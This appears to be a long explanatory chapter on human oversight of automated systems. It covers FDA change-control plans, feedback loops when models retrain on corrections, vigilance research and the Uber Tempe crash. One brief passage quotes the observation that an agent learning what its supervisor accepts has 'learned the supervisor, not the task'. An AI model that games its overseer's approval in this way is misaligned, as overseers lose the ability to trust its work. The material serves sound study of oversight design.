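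A test result applies only to the version tested. If the claims agency measured 98.0 per cent accuracy in January and the model has changed every day since, nobody knows its accuracy in June. An adjustment that stops the double counting of second jobs might also make the model ignore the second of two payslips from a single employer. The agency has to retest the whole model on suitable data to find out. The FDA recommends testing on data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. If the agency used every reviewed claim for training, it would have none left for an unbiased test.

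The FDA also recommends comparing each modified version with both the previous version and the original. Comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. Suppose a developer accepts any version that is at most one point less accurate than the previous one. Five updates that each lose 0.9 points would all pass, leaving the model 4.5 points less accurate than the original. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original would stop the second update, when the total loss reaches 1.8 points.

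A correction to a claim has to take effect before the letter goes out, but collecting labels, training a new version and testing it may take weeks or months. An organisation that retrains its model will therefore often still need somebody who can stop a wrong decision today.

Corrections are also sometimes wrong. In the claims office, 30 of the 90 overrides are mistakes, and a model that learned immediately from each override would learn those mistakes too. Natarajan and colleagues point out that an adversary could deliberately give a system bad advice, so the system has to estimate how credible its human advisers are. Lumbroso (2026) writes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that an agent that learns what its supervisor accepts "has learned the supervisor, not the task", so even honest approval is an imperfect guide.

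### How regulators control changes

Medical device regulation is an example of controlled change. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That would be slow for a model that its maker wants to retrain regularly. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking authorisation again.

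The plan has three parts. A description of modifications specifies what will change. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. An impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The FDA's August 2025 edition of the guidance keeps all three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan would generally break the law by selling the changed device.

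One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained model's sensitivity, the share of real episodes that set off the alarm, must not fall more than a fixed margin below the original device's.

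The FDA leaves the numbers blank. If the original sensitivity were 95 per cent and the margin two points, the manufacturer would have to show, with statistical confidence, that the new version's sensitivity was still above 93 per cent, and also show a significant reduction in false alarms. If the new version passes both tests, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and releases it. If it fails for a reason connected with the planned change, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it.

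The limits are strict. In a variation on the example, the retrained model predicts instability before it begins. The plan did not mention prediction or any method for testing it, so the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can claim the ability. In another example, the plan permits a manufacturer to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the procedure for determining the right answer) from the one in its protocol. That change also requires a new submission.

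An intensive care nurse who recognises a false alarm deals with that one alarm. The recording may later help train a version of the system that gives fewer false alarms, but only if the manufacturer collects it, and the new version reaches the ward only after passing its tests.

The FDA allows for models that change. It describes a range from primarily "locked" devices, updated once a year or less often, to devices that adapt continuously as they receive new data. It is willing to consider plans for automatic changes, although it notes that they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for them. It also asks whether there is a plan to return devices to an earlier version if an update goes wrong.

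European law also permits continued learning, with conditions. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and it requires their instructions to state how accurate they are. Developers will find it hard to vouch for a stated accuracy figure if the model changes every day, though the Act does not forbid daily changes. For systems that continue to learn after release, paragraph 4 requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which possibly biased outputs influence the inputs to later operations.

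A lender's model could produce such a loop. Suppose it wrongly rejects applicants from one district, and the lender retrains it with every rejected applicant labelled as a bad risk. The new version will reject people from that district with more confidence, and its rejections will become the next set of labels. A reviewer who overturns some of the rejections helps those applicants but does little to stop the loop unless the lender also corrects the labels.

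### Exceptions to the argument

Each of the argument's three assumptions can fail. The parameters may change during use, as in a device that learns continuously. A developer may train on the corrections, as email services do with messages that users mark as spam. The assumption that the output depends only on the input and the parameters is also weaker than it seems, because a correction can change the next input.

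If the claims model takes a person's previous refusals into account, a wrong refusal in March makes another more likely in April. If a reviewer overturns the March refusal and deletes it from the claimant's record, the April output may be different even though θ is the same. The correction can therefore help this claimant in both months, but it does nothing for anyone else whose pay the model counts twice.

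Language models are a more common exception, because the conversation so far is part of their input. A programmer who tells a coding agent to write dates with the day first will usually get them that way for the rest of the session. The parameters have not changed, so a new session may begin with the old format. To make the correction last, the programmer can save it in an instruction file that the agent receives at the start of every session.

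Developers can do the same for all users, as the researchers in the German statistics course did when they revised the learning assistant's system prompt without retraining the model. If a new prompt makes an assistant answer more questions correctly, it has improved the accuracy students experience, although θ is still the same. With language models, we therefore cannot conclude that accuracy did not improve just because the parameters did not change.

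The separation between correction and improvement is a common design choice. People build the override to stop or change particular outputs, and they improve the model through a separate process with its own data and tests. The claims agency could connect the two by storing its reviewers' decisions and training a new version of the model on them every few months. Whether that version would be more accurate depends on how often the reviewers were right and on how much the agency can learn about 10,000 claims from the 500 they saw.

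## When corrections are used as training data

The claims agency already pays people to decide 500 difficult claims a day, so using their decisions as training data seems to add no cost. Robot builders and software companies have trained models on people's corrections with great success, but simulations of hospital software suggest that retraining can make a model steadily worse. The result depends mostly on how the labels are produced.

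### One day's log

The reviewers' log for the day holds 500 labels, and 50 of them are wrong. The reviewers introduced 30 of these errors and missed 20 that the model had made. A new version of the model trained on the log would learn the old version's wrong answers on those 20 claims as correct. The log contains none of the 120 errors among the automatic claims.

If the agency trained only on its 90 overrides, a third of its labels would be wrong instead of a tenth, even though overrides look like the most informative labels. They look that way because a label changes the model's parameters most when it differs from the model's prediction.

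The log is also a poor test of a new version. A version that reproduced every reviewer decision would score 100 per cent against the log, even though only 90 per cent of its decisions would be correct.

The agency could add the automatic decisions to the log, counting each one as correct unless somebody had challenged it. If nobody had challenged any, the agency would have 10,000 labels, of which 98.3 per cent would be right. Of the 170 wrong labels, 140 would repeat the model's own errors (the 120 automatic ones and the 20 that reviewers missed). A new version that fitted these labels exactly would make 170 errors a day, as many as the model and the reviewers make together now.

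The harm from wrong labels depends on their pattern. If the 30 mistaken overrides are random, much of their effect averages out over several months of data. If they come from one reviewer who misunderstands the rules on self-employment, the model may learn the same mistake.

Some overrides, like the suspension of refusals after a flood, don't correct a prediction. A reviewer might pay a late claim because the claimant was in hospital. To keep such cases from misleading the model, the agency could ask reviewers separately whether the model read the facts correctly and what should happen to the claim. Only the first answer should be used to train a model that predicts eligibility.

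### Outcomes that nobody sees

The right answer sometimes depends on a later event that the decision itself can prevent anyone from observing. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as an example. The court finds out whether a defendant comes back for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the missing outcomes are the ones that risk-assessment tools are meant to predict.

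More data of the same kind will not solve this, because judges know things that are not in the file. Suppose that, among defendants who have missed two earlier hearings, a judge releases only those who arrive with a relative willing to vouch for them, and one in ten of those released fails to return. If the file doesn't mention the relative, a model trained on these cases will predict a 10 per cent risk for everyone with two missed hearings, including the people the judge detained, whose risk may be much higher.

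Doctors have a similar problem, called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. Doctors know for certain whether a patient has a disease only if they order the definitive test, which they do mostly for patients who already look ill.

The selection can be worse when the model makes the decision. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a decision-maker who scores each applicant and sees the outcome only if the score reaches a threshold. A lender whose model underrates a group of applicants will refuse them and never learn that they would have repaid. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same problem in a proposed AI system with a gate that chooses which actions to carry out. The gate suppresses an action with a low score, so nobody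 observes what it would have achieved, and the score stays low. To avoid this, the designer has to give every candidate some chance of being tried. A bank can do this by making a few loans that its model would refuse, but a court would find it much harder to justify releasing a few defendants whom the judge thinks dangerous.

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction to compare a model with judges without releasing any more defendants. Suppose defendants are assigned to judges at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 while a strict judge releases 80. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are known, and the model removes the 10 it rates riskiest. If fewer of the remaining 80 fail to return to court than of the strict judge's 80, the model has chosen better at that release rate. The method does not reveal what the detained defendants would have done.

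Another approach treats the experts' decisions as labels wherever the experts consistently agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) recommends training on these labels only when there is reason to believe the agreement comes from expertise, since reviewers who share a prejudice will also agree with one another.

Some labels cannot be recovered by any method. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they expect not to recover, and nobody can then know whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that developers should not choose arbitrarily among the possible labels for such patients when so much depends on the choice. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) tests a model with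 ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain, and compares its predictions for the others with experts' judgements of what would have happened. This seems honest, provided that nobody later reports the experts' judgements as actual outcomes.

### Retraining a model on its own mistakes

A reviewer who sees the model's output before deciding may lean towards it, which is one form of automation bias. This may be why the reviewers missed the 20 errors. In medicine, a prediction can change both the doctor's opinion and the outcome.

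*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a model that predicts death in intensive care. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctors believe the prediction and give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The hospital's records now show a correct prediction, and the next version of the model is trained on those records.

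The researchers used the records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. About 10 per cent of the patients had died. They trained a model on early patients and applied it to later ones in batches. When the model predicted that a patient would die but the patient had survived, the simulation sometimes changed the label to "died". The probability of this change represented how much clinicians trusted the model. The researchers then retrained the model on the altered labels, reset its threshold and tested it on patients whose labels they had not changed.

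In one experiment, the threshold initially gave a false positive rate of 20 per cent, so the model wrongly predicted death for a fifth of the survivors. In a batch of 1,000 patients, of whom 900 would survive, that is 180 false predictions of death. If the model is trusted completely, all 180 are recorded as deaths, alongside 100 real ones. Almost two-thirds of the recorded deaths used to train the next version are therefore the old version's errors.

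Under complete trust, the false positive rate rose with every update, meaning the model predicted death for more and more of the patients who survived. The AUC, a common summary measure, barely changed in that experiment and so did not reveal the problem. It is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, and the retrained model still ranked patients in roughly the same order.

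A regularly updated model did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never changed when the labels were clean, but did worse when the labels were altered. Refitting on only the past year's data was among the worst ways to update, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting quickly to a new records system. Refitting on all the data slowed the damage because the training data still included the original clean labels.

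The false positive rate rose more slowly when clinicians followed the model only some of the time and otherwise used their own judgement. The clinicians' own error rate made little difference. The researchers also let clinicians' trust in the model fall as its false positive rate on the original patients rose. This protected one type of model but not another. Because its threshold rose, the second type appeared to improve on the original patients while it got worse on new ones.

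The best remedy was to remove every new patient for whom the model had predicted death before retraining, even when the prediction was correct. Removing only the low-confidence predictions, a seemingly more sensible approach, worked less well than removing cases at random.

As Adam and colleagues say, their simulation is a worst case, since it assumes that a wrong prediction, once believed, always kills the patient. Its main lesson is that altered labels make a worsening model appear to improve.

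### Later evidence from hospitals

A follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), added data on incomes and credit risk and tested several techniques for finding mislabelled examples. On the income data, all the techniques could find labels that the researchers had altered at random, but labels altered by the model's own errors were harder to find. On the credit data, none of the techniques found labels altered by the model's errors any better than chance. A filter that relies on the model has no basis for flagging a label that agrees with the model.

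In simulation, human correction worked better than a stricter threshold. One model had a false positive rate of 20 per cent, and half of its errors, chosen at random, were corrected before they reached the labels. It deteriorated less than a model with a stricter threshold and a 10 per cent rate, though both started with about the same number of wrong labels. A stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, whereas random correction also removes some of the confident ones.

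Asking clinicians for their opinion only after they have seen the prediction is unreliable, because it may have influenced them. Adam and colleagues therefore recommend that, for a random fraction of patients, hospitals record the clinician's opinion just before and just after the prediction appears. If the two opinions suggest the prediction was unreliable, the hospital can leave the case out of the training data.

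A successful prediction causes the opposite problem. If an alert leads doctors to save a patient, the records show that the model flagged someone who survived, which looks like a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this bias grows as the model becomes more useful. A model retrained on such records may learn to ignore the signs that prompted the doctors to act.

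Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback with data from 130,000 critical care admissions. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted death lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) after a single retraining. A new model for predicting death also lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity if the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury.

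Evidence from a working system is less alarming. Since 2020, CHARTwatch has warned staff at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto when a patient on a medical ward is likely to deteriorate. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians and read charts for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented harm, then used the results to set up a simulation of retraining. Each retraining lowered AUC by less than 2 per cent, but the losses added up. Removing patients who had triggered an alert and then not deteriorated from the training data could reduce the loss.

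Data from one hospital cannot show how large the effect usually is. But the Toronto figures suggest that a hospital might not notice the loss from any one update unless it also compared new versions with the original, as the FDA recommends. A hospital could also withhold the model's output for randomly chosen patients so that the output cannot influence their outcomes, but this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the alerts.

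### Active learning

In active learning, the algorithm selects the cases that people label. Suppose an agency has 1,023 old claims sorted by income, and should pay those below an unknown income limit and refuse the rest. The algorithm first selects the middle claim for an expert to label. If the expert says "pay", the limit must be higher, so the algorithm next selects the middle claim of the upper half. Ten labels, rather than 1,023, are enough to find where the limit falls. If the agency chose ten claims at random, it would typically still not know the right decision for dozens of others.

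Real cases have many features and experts make mistakes, so the saving is usually smaller. A common method is to ask experts about the cases the model is least certain about. Natarajan and colleagues say the method aims for better accuracy from fewer examples, which is most valuable where labels are expensive. They also criticize it for treating people as "efficient labeling machines" and wasting much of what an expert knows.

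The claims office chooses cases in much the same way, since it refers the claims on which its model is uncertain. Its log is therefore better training data for borderline cases than 500 random claims would be. But the log, like this kind of active learning, leaves out cases where the model is confident and wrong. The remedy is to add some cases chosen at random.

### Teaching a robot by correcting it

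The simplest way to train a self-driving car is to record an expert driver and train a model to copy the steering. This tends to fail because the expert stays in the middle of the lane. When the model makes a small mistake and drifts towards the edge, it is in a situation that the recording doesn't cover, so it makes a bigger mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a solution called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works as follows:

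1. An expert drives, and the developer trains a first model on the recording.
2. The model drives. In early rounds, the expert may take some of the steps.
3. For each situation that comes up, the expert gives the action they would have taken.
4. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new model on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the version that performs best in validation.

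In DAgger, the model's driving determines which situations the expert labels, so they include ones at the edge of the road. If a copying model errs with probability ε in situations the expert would meet, its expected mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. With DAgger they grow roughly in proportion to Tε, as long as the expert can recover from a mistake without making many more. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a drive of 100 steps, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1.

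Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game. A model that only copied the expert's driving did not improve with more recordings, because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, the car no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds.

People find step 3 awkward when they have to steer a car that ignores them. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *HG-DAgger* ("HG" stands for "human-gated"). The model drives while the expert watches. When the expert judges that the car is getting into trouble, they take over completely, drive until it is safe and hand back control. The developer adds only the expert's driving during these takeovers to the earlier data, then trains the model on the combined set. In simulation and on a real car, HG-DAgger worked better than both ordinary DAgger and copying.

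When the expert takes over in HG-DAgger, the override also serves as a label. Unlike an entry in the claims log, it comes from someone who sees the whole drive, takes over only when needed and shows how to recover. But the method depends on the expert noticing trouble in time.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) went further in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Science Robotics* in 2025. In their system, HIL-SERL, a robot arm practises a real task, such as inserting a memory module into a circuit board, and receives a reward when a classifier detects success from camera images. An operator can take control at any moment, and the system learns from both the operator's movements and the robot's own attempts.

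The robots reached near-perfect success rates after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation and worked 1.8 times as fast. Much of this is due to the reward. A system that only imitates its operator also copies the operator's hesitations, but here a correction is treated as an action worth trying, and the reward is used to check whether it worked.

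Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combined the same ingredients in a larger model in November 2025. Its method, Recap, trains the model on demonstrations, operators' corrections and the robot's own attempts. Recap grades the robot's actions using a second model's estimates of how close the robot is to finishing, but treats operators' corrections as good actions. The company reports that Recap more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry.

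### Accepted and rejected code

Cursor, a code editor, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke or ignore. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company explains how it trains on these responses. Suppose that it wants to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25 per cent. It can give the model a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is:

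0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so the model gets a higher reward by not showing suggestions with a lower p. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated.

Cursor's suggestion feature was handling over 400 million requests a day. Cursor released a version, collected users' responses to it and trained on them, so the data always described the model's current behaviour. The release and collection steps took about two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them.

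The users had seen each suggestion before judging it, so their labels were not independent of the model. This matters less here because Cursor wanted suggestions that people accept, and it could observe acceptance directly. But acceptance does not measure whether the code is correct. A programmer may accept a line that contains a bug and discover it a week later, and the reward does not change. The figures therefore show that users found Cursor less annoying and liked its suggestions more, but not that its code had fewer faults.

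### What a useful correction needs

Some authors want oversight systems to learn from corrections routinely. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends building a learning loop into medical software from the start. Its example is a platform on which radiologists label new scans and refine the model's outlines, and developers retrain the model on selected cases almost immediately. The guide discourages retraining without this human supervision. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* calls for factory systems that adapt to workers' feedback, but found no publicly documented and validated system that combines such feedback with live monitoring of the workers and adaptive scheduling.

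Their case is reasonable, since a model that never changes also goes out of date. But whether corrections help depends on who picks the cases, whether the label is independent of the model, whether anybody sees the true outcome, and whether the developer tests each new version before release. The examples compare as follows.

| | Who picks the cases | Is the label independent of the model? | Does anyone see the true outcome? | How do developers test a new version? |
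|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims log** | The model, by its uncertainty | No, reviewers see its output | Rarely, for refused claims | Not with the log alone |
| **Simulated intensive care model** | Nobody, all new patients count | No, predictions change the outcome | Only under the care given | On patients with unaltered labels, which a hospital may lack |
| **Active learning** | The algorithm | Yes, if labellers do not see its output | Often the expert's answer is the best available | On separate labelled cases |
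| **DAgger** | The model, by where it drives | Yes, the expert gives their own action | Yes, the car stays on the road or leaves it | By driving with it |
| **HIL-SERL** | The robot and the operator | Partly, the operator reacts to the robot | Yes, the task succeeds or fails | In trials of the task |
| **Cursor** | The model, by what it suggests | No, users see the suggestion | Acceptance yes, correctness no | On live users |

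Being able to check the true outcome seems to matter most. A robot that installs memory modules can learn from imperfect operators because each module is either in its slot or not. A benefits agency has no such test for its decisions, so it has to be more careful with its labels.

The agency could draw 200 of the 9,500 automatic claims at random each day and give them to reviewers who cannot see the model's output. About 1.3 per cent of the automatic claims are wrong, so the sample would contain two or three errors a day, or around 630 in a year of 250 working days. To estimate its overall error rate, the agency would count each sampled claim as 47.5 automatic claims.

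On referred claims, reviewers wrongly overturned about 7 per cent of the model's correct decisions. If they did as badly on the sample, they would report about 14 false errors a day alongside the two or three real ones. Automatic claims are probably easier to review, but even a 2 per cent error rate would produce more false errors than real ones. A second reviewer would therefore have to examine each disagreement, also without knowing which answer came from the model.

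The agency should also keep part of this sample out of training and use it to test each new version. If a new version is tested only against the ordinary log, a higher score could mean that it is more accurate, or only that it better predicts what reviewers will let through.

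## Watching for rare failures

A reviewer at the claims office knows that each referred claim needs a decision, but an operator who monitors a running system usually gets no such prompt and has to notice a fault among hours of normal readings. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, suggested that detecting failures is perhaps the supervisor's central task, since the automated system handles control as long as nothing is wrong. He described normal supervision as essentially a search, in which the operator scans many variables to check that each is within its limits.

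### Hits and false alarms

Since the early 1960s, psychologists have analysed this kind of task with signal detection theory. A hit is a fault the operator reports, a miss is one the operator does not report, and a false alarm is a normal case the operator reports as a fault. The hit rate is the share of faults reported, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases reported as faults.

A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since an operator who reported every case would never miss a fault. The theory assumes that each case gives the operator some amount of evidence for a fault, such as how odd a reading looks. Faults look odder on average, but some normal cases look odd too. The operator reports a fault when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart faults and normal cases are on average, in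 standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645. An operator with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. An operator can change the criterion at will, but raising d′ takes better training, a clearer display or more time to look.

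### When almost every alarm is false

If only 1 case in 1,000 is faulty, even that operator's alarms will be mostly false. Among a million cases there are 1,000 faults, of which the operator reports 900. The operator also raises false alarms on 5 per cent of the 999,000 normal cases, or 49,950 of them. Only 900 of the 50,850 alarms, about 1.8 per cent, are real.

Anyone who investigates these alarms will find about 55 false ones for each real fault, and will probably start to demand stronger evidence. The table shows what happens if the operator's d′ stays at 2.93 and only the criterion becomes stricter.

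| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million cases | Faults found, out of 1,000 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 900 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 726 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 435 | 30% |
| 0.0066% | 66 | 185 | 74% |

The last row gives the criterion that minimises total mistakes, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. An operator who wanted to be right as often as possible would choose it, and would miss more than four faults in five. Missing most rare faults can therefore be a sensible response to their rarity rather than a sign of laziness or fatigue. It is the wrong response where a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as in a cockpit, but the operator experiences false alarms every day and may never experience a miss.

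The same arithmetic applies when a machine raises an alarm and a person decides whether the alarm is real. A later section on workload covers how people cope with large numbers of alerts.

Experiments confirm that rarity reduces detection. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review concerned with tank crews, reports that people detect signals faster and more accurately when the signals are more frequent. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes a 1960s experiment in which people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the others. The researchers varied the share of rows with a larger disk from 2 to 36 per cent. Hits and false alarms both became more common as that share rose, as one would expect if people were adjusting their criterion.

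### Attention over a watch

Research on this problem began with British radar operators in the Second World War, who flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay looking for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

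Mackworth built a simulated radar display called the clock test, in which a pointer moves round a dial in jumps and occasionally makes a double jump. *The neuroelectrophysiological and behavioral effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* describes a later computer version. A dot moves every two seconds for about 33 minutes and makes 32 double jumps, roughly one in every 31 moves. The participant must press a button within a second of each double jump.

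In Mackworth's two-hour sessions, detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly. Later experiments found the same pattern, known as the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline ends after 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15. In especially demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes.

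An operator's hit rate can fall for several reasons, and the false-alarm rate helps to separate them. Suppose the hit rate falls from 90 to 72 per cent during a watch. If the false-alarm rate also falls, from 5 to 1 per cent, d′ stays at about 2.9, and the operator has only become more cautious about reporting faults. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5 per cent, d′ drops to 2.2, so the operator has become worse at telling faults from normal cases.

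If an operator looks away for a fifth of the time and reports nothing during those periods, hits fall to 72 per cent and false alarms to 4 per cent, which gives a d′ of 2.3. This looks like a loss of sensitivity combined with a stricter criterion, even though the operator performs as well as ever when looking.

In 1963, two of the first studies to apply the theory gave conflicting results. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became more cautious over a watch, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that people became less sensitive. *Vigilance and Target Detection* mostly supports the caution explanation, and limits true losses of sensitivity to very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events. Klein and Feltmate note that researchers have recently challenged even these losses, partly because many studies recorded so few false alarms and partly because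 people may have stopped paying attention for a while. The cause matters in practice because a camera can detect when someone looks away, but not when someone looking at the screen has become too reluctant to report a fault.

### Boredom or mental strain

Psychologists also disagree about why attention lapses. Some argue that monitoring is too dull, because alertness depends on variety and almost nothing changes on the display. Others argue that monitoring is hard work, because the operator has to keep comparing what is on the screen with what a fault would look like and cannot sustain that effort for long.

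The strain account explains why detection gets worse when normal events come faster, even when the proportion of faults stays the same. If people missed faults because too little was happening, a busier display should help. Detection also gets worse when events come at irregular intervals, apparently because people can no longer rest between them. In another experiment in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could detect the signals almost automatically. Their performance then stayed stable throughout the session, whereas detection that still took deliberate effort declined.

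Boredom explains other results better. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call restored performance, even though it provided little rest. In several studies, people monitored 6 to 36 sources at once for hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed many signals throughout. But Jerison found that monitoring three displays made the decline worse, and Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demands helped only up to a fairly low level.

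Neither account explains all of this. Monitoring can plausibly be both dull and tiring, because it demands continuous effort but gives the operator almost nothing to respond to. That would explain why giving an operator more to do only sometimes helps.

### Automation that usually works

In a clock test the person is the only detector, whereas an operator of an automated system is usually a second one, who has to catch the faults that the automation misses. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments, in which 40 people took part, on how the automation's reliability affects this task. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the same design in detail, as used with 24 people.

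The participants sat at a simulated cockpit, where they kept a target centred with a joystick and transferred fuel between tanks by hand while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes. The computer corrected the ones it detected within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key.

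For some participants, the computer detected the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected constant reliability to encourage people to make up their minds about the computer early and stop checking.

People with the variable system eventually detected over 80 per cent of the faults that the computer missed. Those with the constant system detected far fewer, and the difference was significant in every block after the first. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic detection. The constant group improved but still detected fewer faults than the variable group.

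The instructions may account for some of the misses. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but also to catch anything the computer missed. The groups all heard the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the difference between them, but they do suggest that the misses came from how people divided their attention. The 1993 paper supports this, since people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. Complacency in these experiments therefore meant checking the automation too little while busy with something else.

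In the 1992 results, people whose computer always caught 14 faults did about as well as those whose computer always caught 9. This surprised the researchers, and it does not support the common claim that better automation makes people more complacent. But with so few participants they could easily have missed a modest difference, and even the better computer missed a fault every five minutes on average. The researchers suggested that complacency could still limit performance when automation that had been at least 99 per cent reliable fails completely, but they did not test such a system.

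### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, had an operator in the driver's seat. Her job was to monitor the road and the automation with her hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. She also had to note unusual events on a tablet and take control in an emergency.

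The operator had three weeks' training, no disciplinary record and a reward for good performance. She had already completed this route 73 times with the automation on, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. That night, her phone streamed a television programme for the whole trip. Video from inside the car showed that she was looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone, for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

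| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected anyone | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent, but suppresses braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
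| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer left |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. This is the same trade-off between misses and false alarms, but here engineers had set a strict criterion for the software and relied on the operator to catch what it missed. They did not have the software warn the operator when it first detected a possible collision.

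The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight and weak precautions against complacency among the contributing factors.

Uber had also set its system to disable the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking when it was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not handle commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these figures are probably optimistic.

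Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The second person could also have noticed hazards, and their presence would have made it awkward for the driver to watch television. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two safety drivers.

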